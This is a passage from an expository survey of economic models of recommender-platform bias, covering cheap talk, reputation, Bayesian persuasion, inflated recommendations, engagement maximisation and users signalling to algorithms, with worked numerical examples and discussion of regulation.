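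Kim and Kim show that regulating a platform's commission can increase its bias toward its own goods. A lower commission makes outside sales less attractive to the platform. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Platform Bias*, also treat fees and self-preferencing as substitutes and warn of unintended consequences for consumers.

### Reputation

*Product Recommendation and Self-Preferencing* (Kim, 2025) models a monopoly platform and a consumer who meet either once or indefinitely often. If they meet once, the platform cheats some of the time and the consumer sometimes leaves. If they meet repeatedly, the result depends on how well the consumer can detect cheating.

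The running example shows how much detection matters. Suppose the user trusts the platform until she catches it in a bad recommendation, and ignores it from then on. Let δ be the weight the platform gives to her next visit relative to this one, which will be low if it is impatient or she may not return. A bad recommendation earns the platform 1 today and puts at risk the 0.3 it would earn on each later visit. If she notices every bad recommendation, honesty pays when

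0.3 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 0.77. If she notices only one in ten, the expected penalty is a tenth as large and δ must be at least 0.97.

Honest mistakes make this harder. A user who leaves after one bad recommendation will sometimes punish a platform that did its best, but if she forgives too easily, the platform can pass off cheating as error. Kim finds that when monitoring is imperfect, cheap talk from the consumer to the platform can help, because she can share some of what she observed. Ratings and "not interested" buttons might serve this purpose.

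Reputation is weakest when the harm comes from what the platform left out. Someone who buys a mediocre kettle can judge that kettle, but not the better one that never appeared on her screen. If she has no chance of noticing, the penalty is zero and even a very patient platform gains by cheating. In a reputation model by Olszewski (2004), which Blume and colleagues summarise, a sender who cares enough about seeming honest will reveal everything. That result has a similar limit, because the model gives the receiver some information of her own.

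Outside researchers can sometimes detect practices that users would miss. They discovered that Amazon's Canadian site hid alternatives to house-brand products by comparing it with the US site, which few shoppers would think to do. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Waldfogel, who found that Amazon's own products ranked an average of 24 positions above similar listings from outside sellers. The gap shrank after September 2023, when the European Commission designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that brings extra duties under EU law. The timing suggests that scrutiny had an effect, though other changes at Amazon could have contributed. Jürgensmeier and Skiera, whom Pires and colleagues also cite, object that search position is too narrow a measure and that researchers should count a product's exposure across the whole platform.

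Repeated dealings can even create a motive to mislead. In Drugov and Jeon's model, a streaming platform has a reason to bias its recommendations only when it faces future bargaining.

### Do users know the bias?

All these results assume that the user knows what the platform wants. Babbling does no harm to a user who ignores it, but one who believes and follows every recommendation in the running example loses 0.4 on average, while the platform earns 1 each time.

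Many people may be closer to the second case. A legal update from the Korean law firm BKL summarises a report that found consumers often treat search rankings as objective indicators of quality or relevance. This account is second-hand and does not show how much such consumers lose.

Blume and colleagues review several ways economists have relaxed the assumption. Morgan and Stocken (2003) let the receiver be unsure whether the sender is biased. A sender who shares the receiver's interests can then reveal low states exactly, but not high ones. Similarly, a user can believe a poor match score but has reason to doubt a good one, because a biased platform would prefer to give good scores. Chen (2006) adds a small proportion of naive receivers and honest senders. Under one further condition, only one equilibrium remains, and it approaches the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model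 as those proportions shrink to zero. The theory therefore still holds when a few users are trusting, but it is a poor guide to a platform where most users are.

### Can a learning system reach the equilibrium?

The platform in Crawford and Sobel's model anticipates how users will interpret each grade. Feedback might have the same effect in a ranking system, which does not reason about its users this way. When users stop acting on a message, it no longer earns the platform anything, and a system that learns from results will use it less.

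Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested this by having two simple learning programs play the game, one as sender and one as receiver. Each program kept a running estimate of the reward from each option in each situation, usually chose the option with the highest estimate, and experimented less over time. The game had six possible states, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

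Every simulation in the main setting settled, most of them at an equilibrium. The sender's messages became less informative as its bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Below 0.1 they often did worse than the best available, and they communicated perfectly only when the bias was close to zero. In one variant, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver ended up worse off than if it had ignored the sender. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this, but it shows that learning does not always protect the receiver.

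*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) reports a different result for a model in which only the sender learns, while the user always knows its current policy and responds optimally. When the two share a goal, the sender stops babbling without help. If it happens to use one message slightly more often for good films, the user responds a little more favourably to that message. This makes the message more rewarding to use for good films, so the sender uses it for them even more. In simulations with 21 states, the user obtained at least 98% of the benefit of full information. The sender did not become fully honest, because its continued experiments made the user cautious and it learned to exaggerate in response.

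With a bias, no equilibrium is stable and the meanings of the messages keep changing. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the best items share one or more stable labels. The system learns to give each lower item the label of a slightly better one. These labels lose value as the system gives them to worse items, and eventually it stops giving the lowest item its old label. Because the system now uses that label almost only in random experiments, users read it as meaning "about average". The system then gives it to middling items, and the cycle continues. A user who keeps up with these changes learns more than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel, and both the user and the system are better off.

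It is not clear why one study finds equilibrium and the other finds cycles. Experimentation falls to zero in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations but never quite stops in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, which attributes part of the instability to this continued experimentation. The studies also differ in the number of states and in how the receiver behaves. Both use small tables of estimates, far simpler than the neural networks behind a commercial feed.

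Evidence on human receivers is also inconclusive. Condorelli and Furlan interpret laboratory experiments as showing slightly less communication than the best equilibrium allows, but one of the studies they cite is titled *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006).

The favourable result for biased senders also depends on how quickly users learn. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen show that their findings hold when users have to learn the policy, as long as they learn faster than the system does. They conjecture that slower users would get less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. On a real feed, users probably learn more slowly than the system, since they see only their own lists and seldom hear when the company retrains the model or changes its weights.

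## Recommendations under a fixed policy: Bayesian persuasion

With cheap talk, the platform decides what to recommend after it has seen whether the item suits the user, and nothing stops it from recommending everything. Suppose instead that the platform must choose its recommendation policy in advance, users know the policy, and the platform cannot depart from it later. Economists call this commitment. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender with commitment chooses how much to reveal, and the receiver updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

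The standard treatment is Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their main example is a prosecutor who always wants a conviction, facing a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but has to report whatever the investigation finds. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With the right choice of investigation, the prosecutor gets 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows that the prosecutor planned the investigation to get convictions.

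The running example has the same structure. The item suits the user with probability 0.3, and the platform wants her to follow its recommendation either way.

### How many bad recommendations a user will accept

The user can ignore the platform's recommendations, which limits what the platform can do. She follows a recommendation only if, given the policy, following it is at least as good for her as ignoring it. This condition is called the obedience constraint.

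Suppose the platform recommends every item that suits her, and also recommends an unsuitable item with probability x. If she follows every recommendation, her average payoff is

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × x

The obedience constraint requires this to be at least zero, so x can be at most 3/7, or about 43%. The platform earns more the more often she follows, so it chooses exactly 3/7. It then recommends the item with probability

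0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and she follows every time. Half of the recommendations are good and half are bad, which leaves her with an average payoff of 0, the same as if the platform did not exist. The platform earns 0.6, twice what it would earn by being honest.

The model assumes that she follows the recommendation when she is indifferent, but this assumption has little effect on the result. If the platform recommended 40% of the unsuitable items, she would gain 0.02 on average and strictly prefer to follow, and the platform would still earn 0.58.

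Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this solution hold quite generally. First, when the user takes the platform's least preferred action, which here is ignoring the item, she is certain that she is right to do so. This is because the platform recommends every item that suits her, since leaving one out would lose a sale. Second, when she follows a recommendation, she is only just willing to. If she were more confident than necessary, the platform could add a few more bad recommendations and she would still follow them.

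When unsuitable items harm the user more, the platform recommends fewer of them, but she is no better off. If a bad item gave her a payoff of −2 instead of −1, the platform could recommend only 3/14 of the unsuitable items. She would follow 45% of the time, two-thirds of the recommendations would be good, and her average payoff would still be 0.

A user can gain if the platform is unsure how much a bad item hurts her. Suppose half of all users lose 1 from a bad item and half lose 2, and the platform cannot tell them apart. Its best choice is to use the stricter policy for everyone, which earns it 0.45. The looser policy would earn only 0.3, because the more cautious half would ignore its recommendations. Under the stricter policy, the less cautious users gain 0.15 each on average. If the platform learns which group each user belongs to, it can give each group its own policy, and neither group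 gains anything on average.

The obedience constraint also affects what a platform can sell to advertisers. Lee (2021), in *Optimal Recommender System Design*, considers a shopper looking for bug spray on a site with one sponsored place and two products, neither of which is likely to suit her. If the site auctions the place to the highest bidder, she learns only that the winning seller paid more. She ignores the sponsored product, and sellers then have no reason to bid. The site can solve this by giving sellers a discount when their product is a good match, so that the sponsored place carries some information about fit. Google similarly lets relevant advertisements win higher positions at lower prices. In Lee's model, the site needs to do this because the shopper can leave without buying. If she had to choose one of the two products, even a little information about fit would be enough for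 her to follow the recommendation.

### Solving the problem with a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a method for finding the best policy in other cases. It uses a graph of the platform's income against the user's belief, from 0 to 1, that the item suits her. If her belief is below 0.5, she ignores the item and the platform earns 0. If it is 0.5 or higher, she follows the recommendation and the platform earns 1. The graph is therefore a single step, and at her starting belief of 0.3 the platform earns nothing.

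A message moves her belief up or down. The platform can choose how far and how often, subject to one limit: averaged over all the messages she might receive, her belief must still be 0.3. If some messages make her more optimistic, others must make her less so. The best policy in the example moves her to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, and

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

The platform's average income from two such beliefs lies on the straight line between their points on the graph, so the best policy corresponds to the line that passes highest above the starting belief. Here that line runs from the bottom left corner to the top of the step, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. Repeating this for every starting belief traces the curve a string would form if stretched tightly over the top of the graph. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this curve the concave closure, and economists call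 the method concavification.

The shape of the graph determines how much the platform will reveal. If the graph is concave, no line between two of its points rises above it, and the platform does best to reveal nothing. If it is convex, the platform does best to reveal everything. The graph in the example is a step, which is neither concave nor convex, so the platform reveals only part of what it knows.

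Commitment can therefore be good for users. In the match-score example, cheap talk could support only three grades, but a platform with commitment would publish exact scores, which are better for both sides. Users would correct for any known exaggeration, so the platform could not raise their attention on average, and vague scores would only add errors that it also dislikes. The platform that earns 1 whenever the user follows its recommendation has no such interest in accuracy, and it keeps the whole gain from commitment.

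### Picky and flexible customers

The discussion so far has left out the item's price. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev study a firm that sets both a price and a recommendation policy. They find that the firm may recommend a product to people who value it at less than it costs to make.

In their model, a single firm sells one product to two kinds of customer. Flexible customers know what the product is worth to them. Picky customers do not. For half of them it is a good match and for the other half a bad one, and only the firm knows which. The firm always recommends the product to picky customers with a good match, and it recommends it to those with a bad match with probability β. After seeing a recommendation, a picky customer believes that the match is good with probability

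1/(1 + β)

She can be certain if β is 0 and learns nothing from the recommendation if β is 1. The firm must charge the same price to everyone who buys through the same sales channel.

Peitz and Sobolev illustrate the model with a product that costs 75 to make and is worth 110 to a picky customer if it is a good match and 30 if it is a bad one. Suppose that these amounts are in dollars, that the product is worth $80 to a flexible customer (a figure added here), and that 20 out of 100 customers are picky.

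If the firm charges $80, every flexible customer buys. Under an honest policy, the 10 well-matched picky customers buy too, each at a price $30 below what she would have been willing to pay. The firm can't charge them more without losing the flexible customers. But it can use that $30 in another way, by recommending the product to some picky customers it does not suit. It can continue until a recommendation makes a picky customer willing to pay exactly $80. This happens when

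β = (110 − 80)/(80 − 30) = 0.6

She then believes that the match is good with probability 0.625, and 0.625 × 110 + 0.375 × 30 = 80.

| Strategy | Who buys | Profit per sale | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price $80, inflated recommendations | 80 flexible, 10 well-matched and 6 badly matched picky customers | $5 | $480 |
| Price $80, honest recommendations | 80 flexible and 10 well-matched picky customers | $5 | $450 |
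| Price $110, honest recommendations | 10 well-matched picky customers | $35 | $350 |

The firm inflates its recommendations. Six people pay $80 for a product worth only $30 to them. The product costs $75 to make, so each of these sales destroys $45 of value. The picky customers know the policy and still follow the recommendations, because the gains of the ten who come out $30 ahead each equal the losses of the six who lose $50 each.

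The firm's best strategy depends on the share α of picky customers. Its average profit per customer is 5 − α if it inflates recommendations, and 17.5α if it recommends honestly and charges $110. Inflating recommendations is more profitable when α is below about 27%. Above that, the firm recommends honestly and sells only to picky customers, an outcome Peitz and Sobolev call limited sales.

A third outcome is possible in the model because the firm can also sell through a less convenient channel without recommendations, such as a physical shop. If the inconvenience lowers what a customer will pay by $10, a flexible customer would pay at most $70 there, less than the product costs to make. If she valued the product at more than $85, the firm could profitably sell it to her in the shop and charge picky customers $110 online. Peitz and Sobolev call this inefficient bypass, because the inconvenience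 to flexible customers serves only to keep the two prices apart.

Inflation depends on the firm selling to both picky and flexible customers at a single price. If every customer were picky, the firm could set a price that captured the whole value of a good match, and selling bad matches would only reduce its profit. It would also recommend honestly if it could charge the two groups different prices.

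A firm may also recommend too little. In *Biased recommendations and differentially informed consumers*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) replace picky and flexible customers with some who know their own valuation and others who do not. Depending on how valuations are distributed across the population, the firm either inflates its recommendations or withholds them from people who would have benefited. It withholds them when informed customers make a high price attractive, because uninformed customers will pay that price only if a recommendation signals an especially good match.

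### Why compulsory honesty can backfire

A regulator could forbid the firm from recommending the product to anyone it does not suit. With 20 picky customers in the example, this works as intended. The firm keeps the price at $80 but no longer makes the six bad sales, and the well-matched picky customers keep their $30.

With 26 picky customers, the rule makes the firm raise its price from $80 to $110. Honest recommendations would earn it $435 at the lower price and $455 at the higher one, even with only 13 buyers. The 74 flexible customers then go without a product that is worth more to them than it costs to make. Total surplus, the product's value to its buyers minus the cost of making it, falls from $474 to $455. With these numbers, the rule backfires only if between 25% and 27% of customers are picky.

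The problem is larger when one company makes the recommendations and another sets the price. Peitz and Sobolev study regulation using a version of the model in which a marketplace recommends the product and takes a share of the seller's profit on each sale. The seller can also sell through its own website, which is less convenient and gives no recommendations. Suppose flexible customers value the product at $90 and 40 of 100 customers are picky. Without regulation, the marketplace recommends the product to a third of the badly matched customers, everyone buys there at $90, and total surplus is $1,300.

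Under a rule of full honesty, sales through the marketplace at $90 would yield a profit of $1,200. But the seller could instead sell to flexible customers on its own site for $80, earning $300, and charge picky customers $110 on the marketplace. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to leave the seller 60% of the profit and would keep only $480. It earns more by taking nearly all the profit on its own sales and letting the seller move the flexible customers to the website. The marketplace then collects about $700 from the 20 well-matched picky customers. The rule prevents $300 of wasteful sales, but 60 flexible customers now each bear a $10 inconvenience, and total surplus drops to $1,000.

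In this example the rule lowers total surplus if between about 34% and 57% of customers are picky. Below that range it produces the best possible outcome, and above it the rule changes nothing.

The rule doesn't hurt customers in either example. Without it, the price already takes away everything they gain on average, so they can't do worse, and they do better where the rule works. The loss is in profits, so a legislator in this model has a reason to avoid the rule only if they care about profits as well as consumers.

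Peitz and Sobolev also examine other remedies. Limiting the marketplace's share of the profit without regulating its recommendations makes inflation more common, because the limit reduces what the marketplace can earn from bypass. Combining the limit with compulsory honesty can shrink the range in which regulation backfires, here to between 50% and 57%, but does not eliminate it. A regulator could reach the best outcome by requiring the marketplace to recommend honestly if the seller charges a particular price and to give no useful information otherwise. In the example with 40 picky customers, that price would be $86.25. To calculate it, the regulator would need to know the seller's costs and what customers are willing to pay, which would be difficult for one product and hardly realistic for millions.

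### Steering users toward untried items

A platform may also recommend an item that it expects a user to find disappointing, so that other people can learn from her experience. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) gives the example of users who choose in turn between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one. Each would prefer that someone else try the unfamiliar option. If the familiar one turns out reasonably well, nobody may ever try the other, even if it is much better.

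Suppose a town has an old restaurant and a new one. Meals at the old one are worth either 8 or 2, with equal probability, an average of 5. Meals at the new one are worth 12 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, an average of 4. The first diner picks the old restaurant and reports to the platform, which passes her report on. If her meal was worth 2, the next diner will try the new restaurant. If it was worth 8, every later diner will choose the old one, and no one will find out whether the new one is worth 12.

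The platform can do better by revealing less. It recommends the new restaurant to the second diner whenever the old one was bad, and also half the time when the old one was good. When she receives this recommendation, the old restaurant is worth

(0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 8)/0.75 = 4

to her on average, the same as the new one, so she is willing to go. The probability that she tries the new restaurant rises from 50% to 75%, which is the most that any policy can achieve.

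This is the same calculation as in the 0.3 example, and the second diner loses out in a similar way. Her average payoff is 5, the same as without the platform, whereas full information would have given her 6. When the old restaurant is good, sending her to the new one lowers her payoff by 4 on average but raises each later diner's by an average of 4/3. With more than three later diners, the group's total payoff rises.

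Slivkins also describes a method for more general cases. The platform usually recommends whatever currently looks best, but occasionally recommends an option it wants to test. The user can't tell which kind of recommendation she has received, so following it is still worthwhile if the tests are rare enough.

*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) derives the best disclosure policy for a planner who wants to maximise users' total welfare. According to Microsoft's abstract for a talk on this work, the policy is simple, and as the number of users grows, welfare approaches what the planner could achieve by giving orders. *Recommender Systems as Incentives for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) finds that a platform should push a new product very little just after its release, then gradually more often, and stop once it becomes pessimistic enough about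 the product. The early recommendations are credible because the platform does its own research and some users try products without encouragement.

These models assume a benevolent platform. Slivkins acknowledges that the company would often be for-profit, but assumes its goal is well aligned with social welfare. An outsider would find this hard to check, because a platform that recommends a doubtful item to learn about it may send the same message to the same person as one that does so for a commission. The difference would show only in what the platform does next, since an experimenter should stop recommending an item once the results are bad.

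### Does deployed code count as a commitment?

All these results require that the user knows the policy and that the platform keeps to it. Whether a real recommender meets these conditions is disputable.

There is a good case that a recommender commits to its policy in advance, as Bayesian persuasion assumes. A salesperson talking to one customer can decide on the spot to exaggerate, whereas a recommender applies the same program to millions of people, and no employee reconsiders the policy after seeing whether a particular item suits a particular user. Kamenica and Gentzkow give similar examples of senders who learn everything but commit to a rule for disclosing it, such as a school that chooses a coarse grading scale or an agency that chooses a formula for rating hospitals. They add that organisations can commit through reputation as well as contracts.

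Users might also learn the policy without reading any code. Peitz and Sobolev suggest that a few early customers could report publicly whether the firm recommended the product to them and whether they liked it, so that later customers could work out β.

The first objection is that users may not know the platform's policy, even if it is fixed. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver observes the sender's choice of policy, and Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as being about decision makers who understand how information is generated. Suppose a user believes that the platform recommends 3/7 of unsuitable items, and therefore follows its recommendations. If the platform can change its code without her noticing, it will recommend everything and earn 1 per visit instead of 0.6. If she anticipates this, she will ignore the recommendations, and the result is the babbling equilibrium again.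 The platform has the same temptation as in cheap talk, but faces it when it writes the code rather than when it sends each message.

Firms sometimes change their recommendation algorithms. Peitz and Sobolev cite a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon had altered its secret ranking algorithm in 2018 to favour items more profitable for the company. According to the report, Amazon had mainly shown customers the most relevant and best-selling listings for more than a decade. A shopper who had learned from experience how much to trust the ranking would have been relying on an old policy without knowing it. Routine retraining can have the same effect even when nobody at the firm intends it.

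A user also learns slowly from experience which policy she faces. Under the policy with 3/7, half of the recommendations suit her, and if the platform recommends everything, 30% do. After following 25 recommendations, she would expect 12 or 13 good ones in the first case and 7 or 8 in the second, but chance alone typically moves these counts by two or three. Pooling many users' experiences, as Peitz and Sobolev propose, would be faster. Pooling works less well when the system is personalised, because one person's results may be weak evidence about the policy another person faces.

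Persuasion can survive some doubt. Suppose the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the platform has secretly switched to recommending everything. She will still follow if the announced policy is stricter and includes only 2/7 of the unsuitable items, since

0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 × 1 = 3/7

But if she thinks the chance of a secret switch is above 3/7, she will not follow the recommendation even when promised perfect honesty.

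Deployed code therefore looks like a partial commitment. It stops the firm from adjusting its message case by case, but not from choosing a policy that users would reject if they knew about it. How closely a platform fits the Bayesian persuasion model depends mostly on whether users, or somebody they trust, would find out if the policy changed.

### What happens when a platform publishes its policy

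The theory predicts that a platform becomes more persuasive if it can publish its policy and prove that it follows that policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit gains at least as much from persuasion as in any other communication game, including cheap talk. Publication may therefore remove the obstacle of secrecy without shifting power toward users.

| Situation in the running example | Items recommended | Recommendations that suit the user | User's average payoff | Platform's average payoff |
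|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret policy, sceptical user | 100%, all ignored | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Secret policy, naive user | 100% | 30% | −0.4 | 1 |
| Published policy, chosen by the platform | 60% | 50% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Published policy of full honesty | 30% | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A sceptical user gains nothing from publication. She used to ignore the recommendations and now follows them, and the platform takes the entire benefit.

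The shop that sold its own product next to an outside seller's is an even clearer example. Under cheap talk, the shopper limited its cheating by following only one in three of its recommendations for its own product. If the shop publicly commits to the policy it used there, it can't respond to her trust by cheating more, so she is willing to buy every time. The shop's average profit rises from 1 to 2.5, while her payoff stays at 0.25 and the recommendations are no more accurate.

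Publishing the policy can help a naive user, provided that she or somebody advising her understands it. Her average payoff rises from −0.4 to 0, and the platform's falls from 1 to 0.6. A platform therefore has a reason to keep its policy secret if its users already trust it, and to publish the policy if they have stopped believing it.

Publishing source code may not be enough to produce either effect. The code that X released leaves out the live weights, and a user with the full set still would not know how often a recommended post is worth her time. To decide whether to follow a recommendation, she needs the second figure in each row of the table, the share of recommendations that suit people like her. A law could require a platform to publish that figure, but in the example the platform could truthfully report 50% and she would still gain nothing. A rule would have to change the policy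 itself to make her better off.

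## Holding attention by controlling when information arrives

In the running example, the platform earns money when the user follows a recommendation. A site funded by advertising earns money for as long as she stays, whatever she decides. It therefore has a reason to delay the information she came for, but no reason to push her toward a particular product. If it tells her at once, she may leave after a minute, but if she expects never to find out, she won't come at all.

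In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) work out what such a platform would do. Their user wants information before making a choice, can take in only a limited amount at a time, and loses something for every minute she spends. She knows how the platform operates and can leave at any time. The platform controls what she learns and when, but cannot lie to her.

### A choice between two laptops

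In the main example, the user chooses between two options, such as two laptops, and thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. She gains 1 if she picks the right one and loses 1 if she picks the wrong one. If she is right with probability q, her choice is worth 2q − 1 on average, so a blind guess is worth 0. Each unit of time she spends reduces her payoff by 2.

Hébert and Zhong measure information by how much it reduces her uncertainty, for which they use Shannon's entropy:

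Uncertainty = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Her uncertainty is 0.693 when she has no idea which laptop is better and 0 when she is certain. She can reduce it by at most 1 per unit of time on average, so the expected time she needs equals the reduction in uncertainty.

If she could choose the signals herself, she would stop at a certainty of about 73%. Each extra percentage point adds 0.02 to the value of her choice, but the time it takes keeps rising, and beyond 73% the time costs more than the certainty is worth. Getting there takes 0.111 units of time on average, so her net payoff is

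0.462 − 2 × 0.111 = 0.24

The platform would like her to stay longer, so it makes its signals rarer and more precise. If a signal leaves her 91.6% certain but takes 0.405 units of time to arrive on average, her net payoff is

0.832 − 2 × 0.405 = 0.02

This is still slightly better than guessing, so she stays. The platform can go on until she is indifferent between staying and guessing, which happens at about 92.4%.

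| Signals | Certainty when she leaves | Expected time | Value of her choice | Cost of her time | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own choice | 73.1% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Rarer and more precise | 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| The platform's best choice | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

If a unit of time is an hour, her average visit lengthens from about 7 minutes to about 25.

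### Why she doesn't leave earlier

The user would be happy to leave at 73%, but her belief is never at that level. Most of what she sees doesn't change her belief, until one item arrives at a random moment and almost settles the question. Hébert and Zhong call this strategy "dilution". The chance that the item arrives in the next minute stays the same however long she has waited. After twenty minutes without it, she has the same belief and the same expected wait as when she started, so she still has reason to continue if starting was worthwhile.

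Hébert and Zhong show that any optimal policy uses two kinds of signals. A "decisive" signal makes the user certain enough to stop. A "suspensive" signal leaves her at least as uncertain as she was at the start, so she is willing to continue. If she starts at 50%, she is already as uncertain as she can be, so her belief stays there until a decisive signal arrives.

Other starting points allow more movement. If she initially thinks the first laptop has a 30% chance of being better, the platform can raise her estimate to 70% and later lower it back to 30%. Her favourite changes each time, but she is no closer to a decision. With the same costs as before, a decisive signal would eventually take her to about 24% or 76%. A user who starts below 27% or above 73% leaves immediately, because no truthful signals are worth her time.

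Unlike in Bayesian persuasion, the platform gains nothing here from fixing its policy in advance. If the user ever became more uncertain than she was at the start, she would be willing to wait longer, and a platform that could revise its plans would be tempted to release information more slowly. If she became more certain without reaching a decision, she would leave. The platform avoids both problems by keeping her exactly as uncertain as she was at the start, so it never has to promise her a benefit that it would later want to take back.

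### Better informed but no better off

The user ends up with the same payoff as if the platform did not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result for moreish content, but their user has an impulsive side, while the user here makes no mistakes.

Every signal she receives is truthful, and she picks the right laptop 92% of the time, compared with 73% if she had chosen her own signals. The only harm in this model is the time she loses. Whether a platform can deceive someone with truthful signals is a separate question.

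When Hébert and Zhong describe the user's final beliefs as "more extreme," they mean only that she is more certain. They loosely compare the process to going down a rabbit hole, but a user in their model who is 92% certain is right 92% of the time. The model could explain why somebody reads forty reviews before buying a laptop, but not why somebody comes to believe a conspiracy theory.

### What the platform earns money from

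The result also depends on which kind of attention earns the platform money. If advertisements run beside the content and the platform earns the same from every minute she spends, it tells her only about the laptops, but in more depth than she wanted. Hébert and Zhong call this "narrow but deep". Information about anything else would take up as much of her time without giving her a reason to stay.

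A platform that earns money only when she pays attention to sponsored content instead gives her exactly the information about laptops that she would have chosen, mixed with material that is useless to her, a pattern called "broad but noisy". In the example, her preferred signals leave her with a benefit of 0.24. Each extra unit of time reduces that benefit by 2, so the platform can add 0.12 units of sponsored content before she would rather stay away. Her average visit lasts 0.23 units instead of 0.42, and she spends just over half of it on advertising. This assumes that she can't tell the sponsored material from the useful material in time to skip it.

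### When the user keeps some of the benefit

The platform takes everything only because it can move her belief in large jumps. If she could learn only gradually, as from a long series of minor facts, her belief would have to pass through 73% on the way from 50% to 92%, and she would leave at that point. Hébert and Zhong prove that when there are two possible states and beliefs can move only gradually, the platform can do no better than give the user the signals she would have chosen herself. With three or more states, it can still spend some of her time on distinctions that bring her no closer to a decision.

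Limiting the size of the jumps has a similar effect. If no single item could move her belief by more than five percentage points, she would not wait for another item once she was more than 73% certain, so she could never leave more than about 78% certain.

The platform also has to know the user's preferences, and Hébert and Zhong assume it knows them perfectly. If it designed its signals for users who value their time at 2 per unit, a user who values their time at only 1.5 would gain about 0.21 from the same signals.

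Removing the limit on how fast she can learn does not help her. She could then learn the truth immediately, which would be worth 1 to her, but the platform would make her wait half a unit of time on average, and the wait would lower her payoff by 1.

Competition may help more. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024) describes a model by Knoepfle in which several senders compete for one decision maker's attention. In equilibrium, the senders pass on all their information in the shortest possible time. A user who can find the same laptop reviews on another site is much better off than one who cannot.

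### Telling users first what they expect to hear

Saeedi and colleagues also study a platform that cares only about how long the user stays, but their user becomes less interested in the answer as time passes. In a simple version, an informed decision is worth 1 to her and an uninformed one ½, and both values shrink at a continuous rate of 10% per minute. If the platform promises an answer at a fixed time, she will wait at most 6.9 minutes. If the answer arrives at random, with the same chance in every minute, she will accept an average wait of up to 10 minutes, because the chance of a very early answer makes up for the risk of a very late one.

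The random schedule is best for a platform that is more patient than the user. A platform that values attention now much more than attention later prefers to tell the user nothing until a fixed time and then tell her everything.

The timing changes when the user and the platform start with different beliefs. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a certain diet works, while the platform puts the chance at 50%. The platform could promise that, if the diet works, there is a 50% chance it will tell her so in the first ten minutes. She would then see a 40% chance of getting an answer in that time, while the platform would see only a 25% chance. If it made the same promise about bad news, she would see a 10% chance and the platform would still see 25%. An answer ends her visit, so the platform expects both promises to be equally likely to end it in the first ten minutes, but the first gives her a much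 better reason to stay.

Saeedi and colleagues call this "catering to the bias". They show that it always occurs when the user is more patient than the platform, typically after a period in which she learns nothing. When the platform is more patient, catering occurs if the two sets of beliefs are far enough apart.

In the model, the users who stay longest become less sure of their original view, so the platform does not simply reinforce what people already think. If ten minutes pass without good news about the diet, the silence is evidence against it, and the user's confidence falls from 80% to 67%. With personalised news, everybody also learns the truth before leaving, so the bias affects only the order in which the platform reveals information.

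Saeedi and colleagues compare personalised news with public news, where users with different beliefs all see the same signals. Public news delivers information faster, but some users leave before they know the truth. In their simulations, personalised news does not clearly produce more polarisation than public news. They also find that a flat tax on advertising revenue need not change the platform's strategy, because the platform keeps a fixed share of its revenue and so still earns the most by maximising engagement.

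Saeedi and colleagues find that the platform in their model often needs to commit to its policy in advance, unlike the one in Hébert and Zhong's model. They attribute this need to the way both sides discount the future.

### Users who send signals to the algorithm

A user who knows that the platform learns from her clicks may skip a video she would have enjoyed, so that the system stops recommending similar ones.

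*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines when this is worth the effort. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user starts an item after reflection but continues on impulse. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers the user's type from her choices.

In one of his examples, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and keeps her listening for 6 minutes, while the singer is worth 8 and keeps her listening for 10. If she accepts whatever the system plays, it will play the singer. To change this, she has to accept the singer less than 60% of the time, so that calm music produces more engagement on average.

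Whether she has to give anything up depends on the other users. If people like her are common enough, the system will offer calm music from the start, provided that she would refuse the singer often enough. If most users prefer the singer, it will start with the singer, and she has to refuse at least once to show that she is different. She then loses 8 now and gains 2 on every later occasion. If γ is the weight she gives to each step relative to the one before, refusing is worthwhile when

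γ × 10/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ)

or γ > 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to exceed

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5

where r(b) is the value of the item she really wants and r(a) the value of the tempting one. A user who looks fewer than five steps ahead accepts the singer every time, and in effect the algorithm trains her. The closer the two items are in value, the further ahead she has to look. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would need a horizon of 20 steps.

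Shirali then adds a button that costs the user a little effort and gives her no direct benefit. By clicking it, she can show what type she is without giving up the whole item. If the click costs 0.5, she can click and still accept the singer just under 60% of the time, which gives her about 0.6 × 8 − 0.5 = 4.3 in that step instead of 0. The critical horizon falls to

(10 − 4.3)/(10 − 8) = 2.85

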